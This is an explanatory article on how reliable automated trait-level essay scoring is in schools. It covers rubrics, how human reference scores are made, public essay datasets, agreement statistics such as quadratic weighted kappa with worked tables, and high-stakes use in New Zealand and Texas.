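# Reliability of automated multi-trait essay scoring in schools: what trait-level scores can and cannot be trusted to show

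## What trait scores are and how machines came to give them

In automated essay scoring, a computer program marks written work. For most of the method's sixty-year history, programs usually gave a single mark for the whole essay. Many now give several marks, called trait scores, one for each aspect of the writing, such as the quality of the ideas, their order, and the correctness of spelling and grammar. In some school systems, trait scores count towards results that decide whether a pupil gets a certificate or how the state rates a school.

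### One essay, scored two ways

Suppose a teacher asks a class of fourteen-year-olds whether school should start later, and one of them writes this:

> School should start at ten. My brother is fifteen and he cant fall asleep before midnight even when he trys, so at eight he is in maths with his eyes shut. The bus is a problem to because it comes at seven. Last winter our first lesson got moved to ten when the heating broke and nobody was late all week, Mr Hall said it was the best week he had. Some parents leave for work early so they would need a breakfast club. And teenagers sleep later than little kids its how there body works. So ten is better.

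A teacher might read it through once and give it 2 out of 4. That is a holistic score, a single score for overall quality. In analytic scoring the teacher gives a separate score for each trait, a trait being one aspect of writing with a scale of its own. To keep the scales steady from one essay to the next, the teacher works from a rubric, the written description of what earns each score point on each trait. With an invented rubric of three traits, each running from 0 to 4, the result could look like this:

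| Trait | Score | Rubric wording for that score | What earns it here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 3 | Specific reasons, most of them developed | The week of late starts is real evidence and the breakfast club answers an objection, but the bus point goes nowhere |
| Organisation | 2 | A clear opening and ending, with the points between them in no clear order | The fact about teenagers' sleep belongs next to the brother and turns up after the objection |
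| Conventions | 1 | Frequent errors of several kinds, though the meaning survives | "cant", "trys", "to", "its", "there", and two places where sentences run together |

A classmate might hand in a tidy, nearly faultless page whose only argument is that sleep is important. That essay might get 1 for content, 2 for organisation and 3 for conventions, and the same holistic score of 2. The trait scores, if they are right, show a difference between the two pupils that the holistic score does not, and a teacher would want to help each of them quite differently.

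Rubrics differ in how they divide writing into traits. The Texas Education Agency's *English I Reading Language Arts Constructed-Response Scoring Guide* (2026), written for one of the state's STAAR tests, has two traits, organisation and development of ideas (0 to 3) and conventions (0 to 2). New Zealand's national writing test has four, each worth 0 to 4. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026), an independent evaluation for the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA), lists them as accuracy, content, language and structure. Word choice counts towards organisation and development in Texas and towards language in New Zealand. Anyone using a trait score needs to read its rubric, because "organisation" in one test may include evidence and vocabulary that another test scores under other traits.

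Scoring rules can also make a trait score reflect something other than the trait it names. In Texas, an essay that gets 0 for organisation and development automatically gets 0 for conventions. One pupil's essay in the Texas guide spends two fairly readable paragraphs on the characters' moods but never mentions the stage directions, which the question was about. It received 0 for organisation and development, and therefore 0 for conventions regardless of its spelling.

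The vocabulary is unsettled. A trait is also called a dimension, criterion, domain or, in New Zealand, rubric element. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) calls the agency's procedure "holistic" even though scorers apply a two-trait rubric.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a score would stay the same if someone scored the essay again, or if the pupil wrote another essay. Computers make rescoring much more consistent. Powers, Burstein and colleagues pointed out in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (2000) that a computer does not get tired or impatient, and that two computers running the same program will almost always agree exactly.

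A pupil's writing varies from one essay to the next, even when a program measures it consistently. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Ellis Page used a program to count features of two essays that the same pupils had written about a month apart. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the correlation between the two sets of counts was 0.63 for average sentence length, 0.55 for essay length and only 0.23 for the number of spelling errors. The program counted the same way both times, so the differences must have come mostly from the pupils and their topics. A conventions score based on one essay is therefore unstable too, even if the program counts accurately.

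Validity is how far the evidence supports the meaning people give to a score and the use they make of it. A score can be highly reliable without being valid. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, noted that a program that measures only the length of an essay can agree with human scorers almost as well as the scorers agree with each other, because longer essays tend to be better. They added that such a system is clearly not valid. A word counter would give the essay on school hours the same score for organisation if its sentences were in reverse order.

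One way to check whether scores are valid is to compare them with evidence from outside the test. Powers and colleagues compared human and machine scores on essays by prospective graduate students with other signs of writing skill, such as the students' success with writing in their courses. Both kinds of score correlated modestly with these signs, the machine's somewhat more weakly. This is useful evidence about one overall score for adults applying to graduate school. It does not show that a content score for a twelve-year-old is valid, because validity depends on how a particular score is interpreted and used and is not a general property of a scoring program.

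### Four claims that people rest on a trait score

The same number, say 2 for organisation, can serve as the basis for quite different statements.

The most modest claim a trait score can support is that one short essay, written on one occasion, meets the rubric at a given level. This requires evidence that trained people applying the rubric to the same essays give the same scores on each trait, and that the machine's score depends on the things the rubric describes. Most published studies measure agreement with human scorers, so this claim has the most evidence behind it.

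A teacher will more often want to say that a pupil is better at organisation than at grammar. The pupil above scored 2 for organisation and 1 for grammar, so an error of one point in either score may close the gap or double it. The scales also differ, since 2 is the top mark for conventions in Texas but a middling mark for organisation. The gap may also be common among pupils. Among the New Zealand scripts that Dong and Darr reviewed from May 2026, human markers' averages across the four writing tasks were between 2.28 and 2.44 for accuracy and between 2.73 and 2.88 for content. A pupil with 3 for content and 2 for accuracy therefore has much the same profile as the average pupil, and a report that singled out accuracy as a personal weakness would mislead. To say that a pupil is better at one trait than another, a teacher needs evidence that the gap recurs in the pupil's other essays, that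 it is unusual among pupils of that age, and that the machine measures the two traits separately.

Saying that the pupil has improved means comparing two essays, usually written for different tasks, and the second task may have been easier. The scorer may also have changed. NZQA retrains its program between tests, and Dong and Darr found that its total scores, out of 16, averaged 0.51 of a point below human markers' totals in the September 2025 sample and 0.29 below in the May 2026 sample. NZQA selected the two samples differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a shift of that kind would raise a pupil's marks even if their writing had not changed. A claim of progress needs tasks of known difficulty, a scorer that stays equally severe, and a gain larger than the ordinary variation between two essays by one person.

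The claim that goes furthest beyond the scores themselves is that a school teaches content badly. Averaging over a few hundred pupils reduces random errors, but not errors that run in the same direction for all of them, such as those that occur when a machine marks down a style of writing common in that school. Pupils' starting points also differ between schools. NZQA's *NCEA Co-Requisite Assessments* (2026) reports that 81.1% of pupils at schools with fewer socio-economic barriers achieved the writing standard in 2025, against 47.5% at schools with more. That difference does not show how well the schools teach. Blaming the teaching would require results for pupils with similar starting points, over several writing tasks, from a scorer known to treat different groups alike.

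Each of these four claims needs its own evidence. A program that matched human scores exactly on every essay would establish the first claim but not the other three.

### From counting commas to language models

Machine scoring began with Page, who started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964 and published his first results in 1966. He distinguished "trins", the qualities a reader cares about, from "proxes", the countable features that tend to accompany them. Apt word choice is a trin, and the proportion of uncommon words is a prox for it. His program measured 30 proxes in each essay, including commas and average word length, and found the weights that best predicted teachers' marks. In 1966 Page also produced trait scores. He had teachers score 256 essays for ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity, and predicted all five scores from the same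 30 proxes. The organisation score, the first produced by a machine, was the least accurate of the five, and it came from a program that largely ignored the order of the words.

The testing company ETS has used its program e-rater since 1999, at first alongside a human reader on a business-school admissions test. By 2006 e-rater relied on a small set of measures tied to named aspects of writing, such as grammar and organisation. Later systems used neural networks, which learn their own representation of a text from examples, so nobody has to choose what to measure.

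General language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini can score essays from written instructions, without learning from human-scored essays. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies of these models up to August 2025. Of these studies, 37 used analytic rubrics and only three focused on elementary pupils. Agreement with human scorers ranged from no better than chance to nearly perfect.

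Page's 30 counts and the first e-rater are outdated, and so are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that appear most often in those studies. But school systems still use scoring engines, which are programs fitted to human scores.

### Where the scores count in 2026

New Zealand uses machine scoring in a test that can determine whether pupils receive their main school qualification, the National Certificate of Educational Achievement (NCEA). According to the Ministry of Education's *NCEA Co-requisite* page, pupils must meet a separate literacy and numeracy requirement to receive the certificate at any level. Until the end of 2027, they can meet it through dedicated standards, one of which is writing, or by other routes. From 2028, the dedicated standards will be the only way.

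NZQA piloted machine scoring on over 36,000 writing assessments in 2024. In May 2025 over 55,000 pupils sat the writing test, and machine scoring helped return their results three and a half weeks earlier than the year before, according to NZQA's chief executive, Grant Klinkum (2025), in *Embracing AI in student assessments*. NZQA's *AI Marking and Assessment* reports that experienced markers rechecked over a third of the responses, those near the boundary between passing and failing. A newer engine scored the May 2026 test, again with human marking concentrated near that boundary, according to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*.

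The engine scores each of two pieces of writing on four traits, but the pupil receives a single grade, Achieved or Not Achieved. Small errors in the same direction on several traits therefore matter more than a larger error on one trait that is cancelled out by an opposite error on another. Pupils who fail can try again, with tests in May and September. By June 2026, 2,687 pupils had attempted the writing standard at least four times without achieving it. RNZ's *NCEA hurdle trips up 15,000 students* (2026) reports that about 5,000 pupils in Year 13, the last year of school, and 10,000 in Year 12 had not met the full requirement by the end of 2025 and so could not receive a certificate. These figures cover reading and mathematics as well as writing, and they show the stakes for pupils but don't measure how well the engine scores.

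In Texas, an engine has given the first score to essays in the English-language STAAR tests since December 2023, and at least a quarter of responses then go to human scorers. The Texas Education Agency's *Graduation Information* page lists five tests that pupils must pass to graduate, including English I and English II, which both include an essay. STAAR results also affect the A-to-F ratings of schools and districts. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that nine schools and five districts moved up a letter grade after the state rescored some short typed answers, none of which the engine had marked. According to the Texas Education Agency's *HB 8 Phaseout of English II End-of-Course Assessment Graduation Requirement*, a new law replaces STAAR from the 2027–28 school year and drops the English II test. Pupils graduating in 2027 still have to pass English II.

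## The human scores that machines learn from and are judged by

Scoring engines learn from essays that people have scored, and evaluators test the engines against human scores on other essays. The human scores used as targets in training or testing are called reference scores. If raters make the same kind of mistake in both sets of essays, an engine will learn the mistake and the test will count it as correct.

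### Making a reference score

Human scoring starts with a rubric. In *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus*, Crossley, Tian and colleagues describe building one for essays by American pupils learning English. They reviewed 18 articles and 38 existing rubrics, wrote a draft, and revised it after comments from ten teachers and a panel of researchers. The final rubric has an overall score and six trait scores, for cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions, each from 1 to 5.

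A flaw in the rubric affects every score given with it, however careful the raters are. Li and Ng (2024), in *ICLE++*, point out such a flaw in ASAP++, a widely used collection of trait scores. Its content trait covers the clarity of the thesis, the persuasiveness of the argument, the development of ideas and their coherence. No content score fits an essay that develops its ideas well and coherently but has a vague thesis and weak arguments. One rater may reward the strengths while another penalises the weaknesses, and the rubric gives no way to decide which score is right.

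Even a well-built rubric uses phrases such as "frequent errors", which raters understand in the same way only after seeing examples. Organisers therefore choose sample essays to show what each score looks like. For ICLE++, a collection of essays by university students learning English, a writing instructor used selected essays to demonstrate ten traits, each scored from 1 to 4 in half points. The raters still differed by exactly half a point on 31% to 40% of the essays, depending on the trait. When an essay fell slightly short of a 3, some raters gave it 2.5 because it had not reached that level, and others gave it 3 because that was the closest level. The raters told Li and Ng that more sample essays and a description of every half point would probably have helped.

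Candidates then practise. Li and Ng hired six of more than 30 applicants, choosing those whose scores on sample essays came closest to the expected ones. Crossley and colleagues trained 26 raters, nearly all from an applied linguistics department and all of whom had taught English as a second language. These raters scored practice essays in groups and then alone, until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.60. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the real essays, the raters' kappa was below 0.60 for all six traits. Passing a practice round is therefore not enough, and supervisors need to keep checking raters while they work.

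Supervisors look for raters who are severe or lenient, meaning that they give lower or higher scores than colleagues would give the same essays. They also look for drift, which is a change in a rater's standard over time, for example when a long run of weak essays makes an ordinary one look good. Fatigue is another concern because it makes scores more erratic. It is probably a bigger problem in trait scoring, which takes more time and mental effort than giving one overall score (Gaudeau, 2025, *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*). Supervisors can detect drift and fatigue by slipping essays with agreed scores into a rater's pile at intervals.

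Some raters also avoid the ends of the scale, because a middling score is easier to defend. A machine trained on their scores will rarely give top or bottom marks either. In ICLE++, only 25 of 1,006 essays have the lowest or highest score for organisation. The raters may have been cautious, or the set may contain few very good or very bad essays. However, they gave 422 essays the top score for adherence to the writing task, so they were not reluctant to give top scores in general.

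A second, independent rater makes these errors visible. Crossley and colleagues assigned essays to raters at random and told the raters nothing about the writers. Random assignment keeps a severe rater's scores from affecting mostly one school or group of pupils, though it doesn't make the rater less severe.

When two raters differ, someone has to turn their two scores into one. Suppose they give an essay 2 and 4 for organisation. The average is 3, which neither rater gave. The sum is 6, on a scale twice as long. If the raters discuss the essay, they may agree on 2, 3 or 4, depending partly on who argues better. An expert who rereads the essay may choose 2, and the record then no longer shows the 4.

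The public collections combine raters' scores in different ways. In ELLIPSE, raters discussed differences of more than one point, and the published score is the average. In ICLE++, raters discussed their differences until they agreed on a score. ASAP, the collection that ASAP++ extends, adds raters' scores together in some tasks. According to *PsyScore* (2026), trait scores for ASAP's eighth writing task run from 2 to 12, the range produced by adding two scores from 1 to 6. Agreement after discussion is high by design, so readers should check that a figure for human agreement describes the scores before discussion.

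### How far people agree on each trait

ELLIPSE and MEWS both provide trait-level figures for school essays. MEWS contains English essays by upper-secondary pupils in Germany and Switzerland. Its figures use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a version of kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size.

| School essays | Measure | Agreement between human raters |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Cohen's kappa | Overall 0.60; grammar 0.59; conventions 0.58; cohesion, syntax and phraseology 0.56; vocabulary 0.52 |
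| MEWS, first writing task | QWK | Language quality 0.71; organisation 0.68; content 0.66 |
| MEWS, second writing task | QWK | Organisation 0.77; language quality 0.72; content 0.52 |

The lower ELLIPSE figures do not show weaker agreement than the MEWS figures, because they use the ordinary form of Cohen's kappa, which penalizes small disagreements as much as large ones. Comparisons within a row are safer. In ELLIPSE, raters agreed slightly more on the overall score than on any trait. The university essays in ICLE++ show the same pattern more strongly, with a QWK of 0.81 for overall quality and between 0.66 and 0.72 for the ten traits. A trait score therefore tends to rest on weaker human agreement than an overall score for the same essay.

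Agreement also depends on the writing task. In MEWS, agreement on content was 0.66 for one task and 0.52 for the other, while agreement on language quality was nearly the same for both. A single figure for agreement on content can hide a task on which raters disagreed about what good content was.

The raters of ICLE++ explained some of their disagreements to Li and Ng. Their scores for clarity of thesis differed by more than half a point on 21% of essays, because they disagreed about whether a thesis that was clear from the essay but never stated should get a high score. Their scores for adherence to the task differed by that much on 19% of essays. One task consisted of two statements, that the prison system is outdated and that society should not punish criminals, and some raters gave a high score to an essay that dealt with only one of them. Both problems came from gaps in the rubric, which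 the raters closed by agreeing on a rule.

Raters agreed least on coherence in ICLE++, and Li and Ng think this is because judging how well ideas connect depends on the reader's background. They attribute the higher agreement on organisation to a shared idea of good structure, such as an introduction, three paragraphs with one point each, and a conclusion. High agreement can therefore come from a narrow reading of the trait. Raters who look for this pattern will agree with each other, but a machine could match their scores by counting paragraphs.

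Human agreement also limits what a comparison with human scores can show about a machine. Suppose each rater's score is the essay's true level on the trait plus an error, and the two raters' errors are equally large and unrelated. If the raters' scores correlate at $r$, a machine that always gave the true level would correlate with either rater at only $\sqrt{r}$.

QWK is close to a correlation when both sets of scores have the same average and spread, so the MEWS figures can stand in for $r$. For the second writing task, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.52} = 0.72$ for content and $\sqrt{0.77} = 0.88$ for organisation. Suppose an engine correlates at 0.65 with a human rater on both traits. Dividing by the ceiling gives an estimated correlation with the true level of 0.90 for content and 0.74 for organisation, so the engine is much better at content, which the two raw correlations don't show.

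The calculation fails if the raters share an error. If both reward long essays, they agree more, and their shared preference counts as part of the "true level".

### The public collections of trait scores

Most published research on trait scoring uses a handful of public essay collections. The table covers the ones with the clearest records of who scored what.

| Collection | Writers | Essays | Traits | Scale for each trait | Raters per essay |
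|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP, tasks 7 and 8 | US pupils, grades 7–10 | 2,292 | Both tasks: content, organisation, conventions. Task 7 also: style. Task 8 also: word choice, sentence fluency, voice | Task 7: 0–3, but 0–6 for content. Task 8: 1–6 | 2 |
| ASAP++, tasks 1 to 6 | US pupils, grades 7–10 | 10,686 | Tasks 1–2: content, organisation, word choice, sentence fluency, conventions. Tasks 3–6: content, adherence to the task, language, narrativity | 0–3, 0–4 or 1–6, depending on the task | 1 |
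| ELLIPSE | US pupils learning English, grades 8–12 | 6,482 | Cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar, conventions | 1–5 | 2 or more |
| ICLE++ | University students learning English | 1,006 | Adherence to the task, thesis clarity, persuasiveness, development, organisation, coherence, cohesion, sentence structure, vocabulary, technical quality | 1–4 in half points | 2 |

In all four, each rater who scored an essay scored all of its traits, so the rater's general impression of the essay could affect every trait score (the halo effect).

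ASAP began as the data for a public competition in 2012. It has eight writing tasks, and only the last two came with trait scores. Sandeep Mathias and Pushpak Bhattacharyya added trait scores for the other six in *ASAP++* (2018), with one annotator for each essay. The essay counts in Li and Ng's *Graph-Based Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2025) imply that 82% of the 12,978 essays have trait scores from a single person. Nobody can calculate human agreement on those scores, because there is no second score to compare. When a study reports that its engine agrees well with the content scores for task 1, it means that the engine agrees with one reader of each essay, and another reader might have scored the essays differently.

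According to *Review of feedback in Automated Essay Scoring* (2023), the overall score in tasks 7 and 8 of the collection is calculated from the trait scores, while in tasks 1 to 6 different people gave the two kinds of score independently. A strong link between trait and overall scores in task 7 is therefore partly a result of how the overall score is calculated.

Like live tests, the public collections have no standard trait names. Gaudeau counted 34 trait names in five collections. In ASAP++, "language" means grammar and spelling, and "narrativity" means how well a response holds together. The rubrics also change from task to task, so *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) uses only the first task and rejects the common practice of averaging a trait's results across tasks.

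Some of the writing in ASAP is hardly essay-length. *Critique of Mark D. Shermis & Ben Hamner* objects that half of the samples in a well-known 2012 study of machine scoring were one-paragraph responses about literature or reading comprehension. In ASAP, responses to tasks 3, 4 and 5 average about 150 words, compared with 350 for tasks 1 and 2. Tasks 3 to 6 have no organisation score.

The ELLIPSE essays come from standardised tests in which pupils had 25 to 30 minutes to write on a computer. About 70% of the writers were economically disadvantaged. Crossley and colleagues considered only essays in which at least 75% of the words were spelled correctly, so the weakest spellers are missing. The rubric measures proficiency in English and has no trait for content or organisation, so an engine's results on ELLIPSE do not show how well it can judge a pupil's ideas.

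MEWS has scores for content, organisation and language quality on two argumentative writing tasks. It is a useful complement to ASAP, though its writers are older and were writing in a foreign language.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) uses two parts of the DREsS dataset. One contains 1,979 usable essays that undergraduates learning English wrote for their classes. The other contains 6,508 essays from several older collections, under a common rubric. Both have scores for content, organisation and language, from 1 to 5 in half points. Kucia and colleagues describe the raters as experts but do not report how many scored each essay. Because the larger part reuses earlier collections, good results on both it and one of those collections may not be independent evidence.

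ICLE++ and the newer part of DREsS come from universities. The ICLE++ essays are mostly 500 to 600 words long, and a machine that scores them well may do worse on a short, hurried essay by a thirteen-year-old. The youngest writers in the collections described here were in grade 7, at about twelve, so there is no evidence here about primary schools. The main public evidence on content and organisation in school essays with more than one human rater comes from two ASAP tasks and two MEWS tasks.

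### What a single consensus score leaves out

Most developers train an engine on one reference score per trait and treat it as the truth. Gaudeau objects that this discards information about how certain the score is. Suppose three raters give one essay 3, 3 and 3 for cohesion, and another 1, 3 and 5. Both essays get a reference score of 3, and an engine learns from both scores as if they were equally certain.

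Gaudeau proposes a measure of confidence that separates the two:

$$C = 1 - \frac{s^2}{s^2_{\max}}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the scores, the average squared distance from their mean, and $s^2_{\max}$ is the largest variance possible. For three scores between 1 and 5, this maximum is about 3.6, from scores such as 1, 5 and 5. The first essay has a variance of 0 and a confidence of 1. The second has a variance of about 2.7 and a confidence of 0.25.

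An engine could learn to predict each rater's scores separately and report low confidence when the predictions diverge, so that a teacher knows which scores to check. This is still a proposal, and none of the trait-scoring studies that Gaudeau reviewed had trained an engine on individual raters' scores. The main obstacle is that most essays have only two or three ratings, and two raters can agree by luck. In the ICNALE GRA dataset, 80 raters scored each of 140 essays, but that is too few essays to train most engines, and college students wrote nearly all of them.

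Item response models address a different weakness of averages, which is that an essay's score depends on who happened to read it. Crossley and colleagues used a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of each essay, the difficulty of each trait and the severity of each rater together. In a common form, the model is:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta + \lambda - \delta - \tau_k$$

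The left side is the logarithm of the odds that an essay gets score $k$ rather than the score just below it. On the right, $\theta$ is the essay's quality, $\lambda$ is the rater's leniency, $\delta$ is the trait's difficulty, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step up to score $k$.

In ELLIPSE, leniency ranged from −1.21 for the most severe rater to 1.67 for the most lenient. If an essay is on the border between 3 and 4 for grammar, a rater with a leniency of 0 is equally likely to give either score. If the choice is between those two scores, the most severe rater has a 23% chance of giving the 4 and the most lenient has an 84% chance. Crossley and colleagues report a reliability of 0.99 for rater severity, which means that the differences in severity between raters were real and consistent, so the high figure is not good news.

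A model that has estimated raters' leniency can remove its effect from the scores, but only if raters share enough essays for the model to distinguish a severe rater from one who received weak essays. The scores published with ELLIPSE are unadjusted averages of the raters' scores, so an essay scored by two severe raters still has a low reference score. The model also distinguished only four levels of proficiency among the essays, even though it used all seven scores from each rater. The published averages have nine possible values for each trait, and a half-point difference on a single trait is finer than the ratings can support.

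Crossley and colleagues used the model mainly to remove essays whose scores did not fit it, dropping 2,408 of the original 8,890 (27%). The scores of the dropped essays varied either more or less than the model predicted. The model assumes one level of quality per essay, so an essay with a rich vocabulary and very poor punctuation could fit badly even if both raters agreed on every trait. Dropping essays this way may therefore have removed some of the uneven writers for whom separate trait scores are most useful. The essays left in ELLIPSE are probably easier for an engine to score than those in a school system, which has to give every pupil a score.

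## Measuring agreement between machine and human scores

Once evaluators have reference scores, they can run an engine on the same essays and compare the two sets of scores for each trait. They commonly use six statistics to do this. Each statistic misses some kind of error, so an engine can look good on one and poor on another.

### Six measures and what they miss

The comparison starts with a table of how many essays received each pair of scores. In this invented example, a human and a machine each scored 100 essays for organisation, from 0 to 2.

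| Table A | Machine gave 0 | Machine gave 1 | Machine gave 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gave 0 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| Human gave 1 | 7 | 28 | 5 | 40 |
| Human gave 2 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 28 | 45 | 27 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays on which the two scores are identical. Here it is 20 + 28 + 20 out of 100, or 68%. The other 32 essays count equally as disagreements, whether the scores differ by one point or two.

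Adjacent agreement usually means the share of essays on which the scores differ by no more than one point, which is 97% here. It is often much higher than exact agreement. In *Improving Reliability Throughout the Automated Scoring Development Process* (Foltz, Rosenstein and colleagues, 2012), a paper from the testing company Pearson, human raters scored four writing tasks on an eight-point scale. They agreed exactly on 56% to 64% of the essays and within one point on about 95%. On a scale from 0 to 2, adjacent agreement is almost worthless, because a machine that gave every essay a 1 would reach 100%.

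The mean signed error is the average of the machine's score minus the human's. In Table A the machine gives, in total, 17 points too many on some essays and 18 too few on others, so the mean signed error is −0.01. The standardised mean difference (SMD) is the mean signed error divided by the standard deviation of the human scores, or sometimes of both sets pooled, so that evaluators can compare scales of different lengths. The human standard deviation here is 0.77, and the SMD is also −0.01. Both figures show whether a machine is severe or lenient on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel out, as the 32 wrong scores in Table A nearly do. The SMD for all pupils can therefore be near zero even when the machine scores one group too high and another too low.

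A machine that avoids the ends of the scale can still have a standardized mean difference (SMD) of zero. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022), which sets out the testing company ETS's guidelines, includes a case study of an essay test scored from 1 to 5. The standard deviation was 0.96 for the human scores and only 0.75 for those of the better of two engines, because the engines gave more middling scores and the humans gave more 1s and 5s. An engine like that tends to overrate the weakest writers and underrate the strongest.

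Correlation, which is 0.64 in Table A, measures how closely the machine's scores rise and fall with the human's. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015) point out in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems* that a machine can score every essay several points too high and still have a high correlation.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the squared disagreements in the table with those that chance would produce:

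$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that got $i$ from the human and $j$ from the machine. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected in that cell by chance, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of essays. In Table A, 29 essays are one point apart and 3 are two points apart, so the top of the fraction is 29 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 41. The bottom applies the same weights to the expected numbers. For example, the cell for a human 0 and a machine 2 has an expected number of 30 × 27 / 100 = 8.1, which is multiplied by 4. The sum over all cells is 115, so QWK is 1 − 41/115, or 0.64.

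QWK does not distinguish a lenient machine from a severe one, and a moderate shift in either direction barely lowers it. An equivalent formula shows why:

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(H,M)}{\text{Var}(H)+\text{Var}(M)+(\mu_H-\mu_M)^2}$$

$H$ and $M$ are the human and machine scores, and $\mu_H$ and $\mu_M$ are their averages. The gap between the averages appears only in squared form, so if both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.3 adds only 0.09 to a denominator of 2.

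Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) can stay high even when a machine scores too leniently. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, using real scores from a school test of English proficiency. They added the same amount to every score from an engine that had a QWK of 0.90 on a question worth 0 to 2 points. When the machine's average was too high by more than half the standard deviation of the pupils' true scores, QWK was still 0.78, so an evaluator who looked only at QWK would have passed the machine.

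### Why a higher QWK does not always mean a better engine

Now suppose that the same machine scores another trait, on which most pupils perform alike.

| Table B | Machine gave 0 | Machine gave 1 | Machine gave 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gave 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Human gave 1 | 8 | 64 | 8 | 80 |
| Human gave 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 80 | 10 | 100 |

Exact agreement is again 68%, and this time no error exceeds one point. The squared disagreements total 32, but chance would produce only 40, so QWK is 1 − 32/40, or 0.20.

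| Measure | Table A | Table B | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 68% | 68% | How large the errors are, and how many matches are due to chance |
| Adjacent agreement | 97% | 100% | Every error of one point |
| Mean signed error | −0.01 | 0 | Errors that cancel out |
| SMD | −0.01 | 0 | Errors that cancel out, and scores bunched in the middle |
| Correlation | 0.64 | 0.20 | Constant leniency or severity |
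| QWK | 0.64 | 0.20 | The direction of errors, and moderate shifts in the average |

The low QWK in Table B reflects a real weakness. A machine that gave every essay a 1 would have matched the human on 80% of them, more than this machine did. The machine gave ten essays a 2, and the human agreed on only two of them. In Table A, the human agreed with 20 of the machine's 27 top scores.

The machine's average squared error is smaller in Table B (0.32) than in Table A (0.41), even though its QWK is lower. QWK compares the machine's errors with those expected by chance, and the errors expected by chance are smaller when pupils differ less. The size of the errors is more useful for judging how far off a single score may be, while QWK is more useful for telling pupils apart.

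The spread of scores differs a good deal between traits, as it does between organisation and adherence to the task in ICLE++. An engine's QWK could therefore differ between two such traits even if its errors were equally large on both.

Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023) show in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* that quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) can change substantially even when the number of exact matches stays the same. They trained a model on the fourth ASAP writing task, scored 0 to 3, and it reached 66% exact agreement and a QWK of 0.765. They then moved most of the matching scores to 1, keeping the number of matches the same, and QWK fell to 0.599. When they moved those matches from 1 to an end of the scale, QWK rose to 0.855. In another example, two sets of 1,000 scores differ on only four essays but have a QWK of 0.49, because nearly every essay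 got a 9.

The length of the scale also affects both exact agreement and QWK. Suppose a school merges 0 and 1 in Table A into "not yet secure" and calls a 2 "secure". Exact agreement rises from 68% to 83%, because errors between 0 and 1 no longer count, but QWK falls from 0.64 to 0.58. The ETS guidelines also state that shorter scales tend to have higher exact agreement and lower QWK.

How two raters' scores are combined can change the measured agreement. On the third ASAP task, Doewes and colleagues used the same essays and ratings to train one model to predict the average of two raters' scores and another to predict their sum. QWK was higher for the sum (0.702) than for the average (0.675), but ordinary kappa, which gives no credit for near misses, was lower (0.324 compared with 0.515). A developer can therefore raise QWK by adding the raters' scores instead of averaging them.

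Yannakoudakis and Cummins conclude that evaluators should stop using kappa, weighted or not. In one of their examples, humans passed 80 of 100 essays. One machine passes 20, all of which the humans also passed. It agrees with the humans on 40% of essays and has a kappa of 0.12. Another machine passes 75, agrees with the humans on 65%, and has a kappa of 0. The zero seems right, although Yannakoudakis and Cummins treat it as a paradox that the machine with higher agreement has the lower kappa. Humans passed 80% of the essays that the second machine passed and 80% of those it failed, so its results contain no information about which essays deserved to pass.

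Yannakoudakis and Cummins recommend replacing kappa with a coefficient called AC, which assumes less chance agreement when most essays have the same score. With quadratic weights, AC is 0.70 for Table A and 0.88 for Table B. It would be 0.94 for a machine that gave every essay in Table B a 1, so AC is a poor safeguard against a machine that gives nearly every essay a middle score. They are right, though, that kappas from different sets of essays are hard to compare. The safest remedy is to publish the full table of scores for each trait, from which anyone can calculate the agreement statistics.

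### The 2012 thresholds

The best-known pass marks for scoring engines come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). They recommend three checks:

- QWK between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters.
- The SMD should be within 0.15 of zero.

Testing programmes still use these measures. For example, the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* (2024) lists exact agreement, QWK and a standardised difference among its evaluation metrics.

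The figure of 0.70 comes from a rule of thumb about variance. Casabianca and colleagues explain that at a correlation of 0.70, the machine's scores account for about half of the variance in the human scores, because the square of 0.70 is 0.49. The ETS guidelines add that 0.70 is a common minimum for agreement between human raters, and that it seems to have prevented serious problems at ETS and elsewhere. That experience is mostly with scores that feed into a larger total, so it is weaker support for a trait score that a pupil sees on its own.

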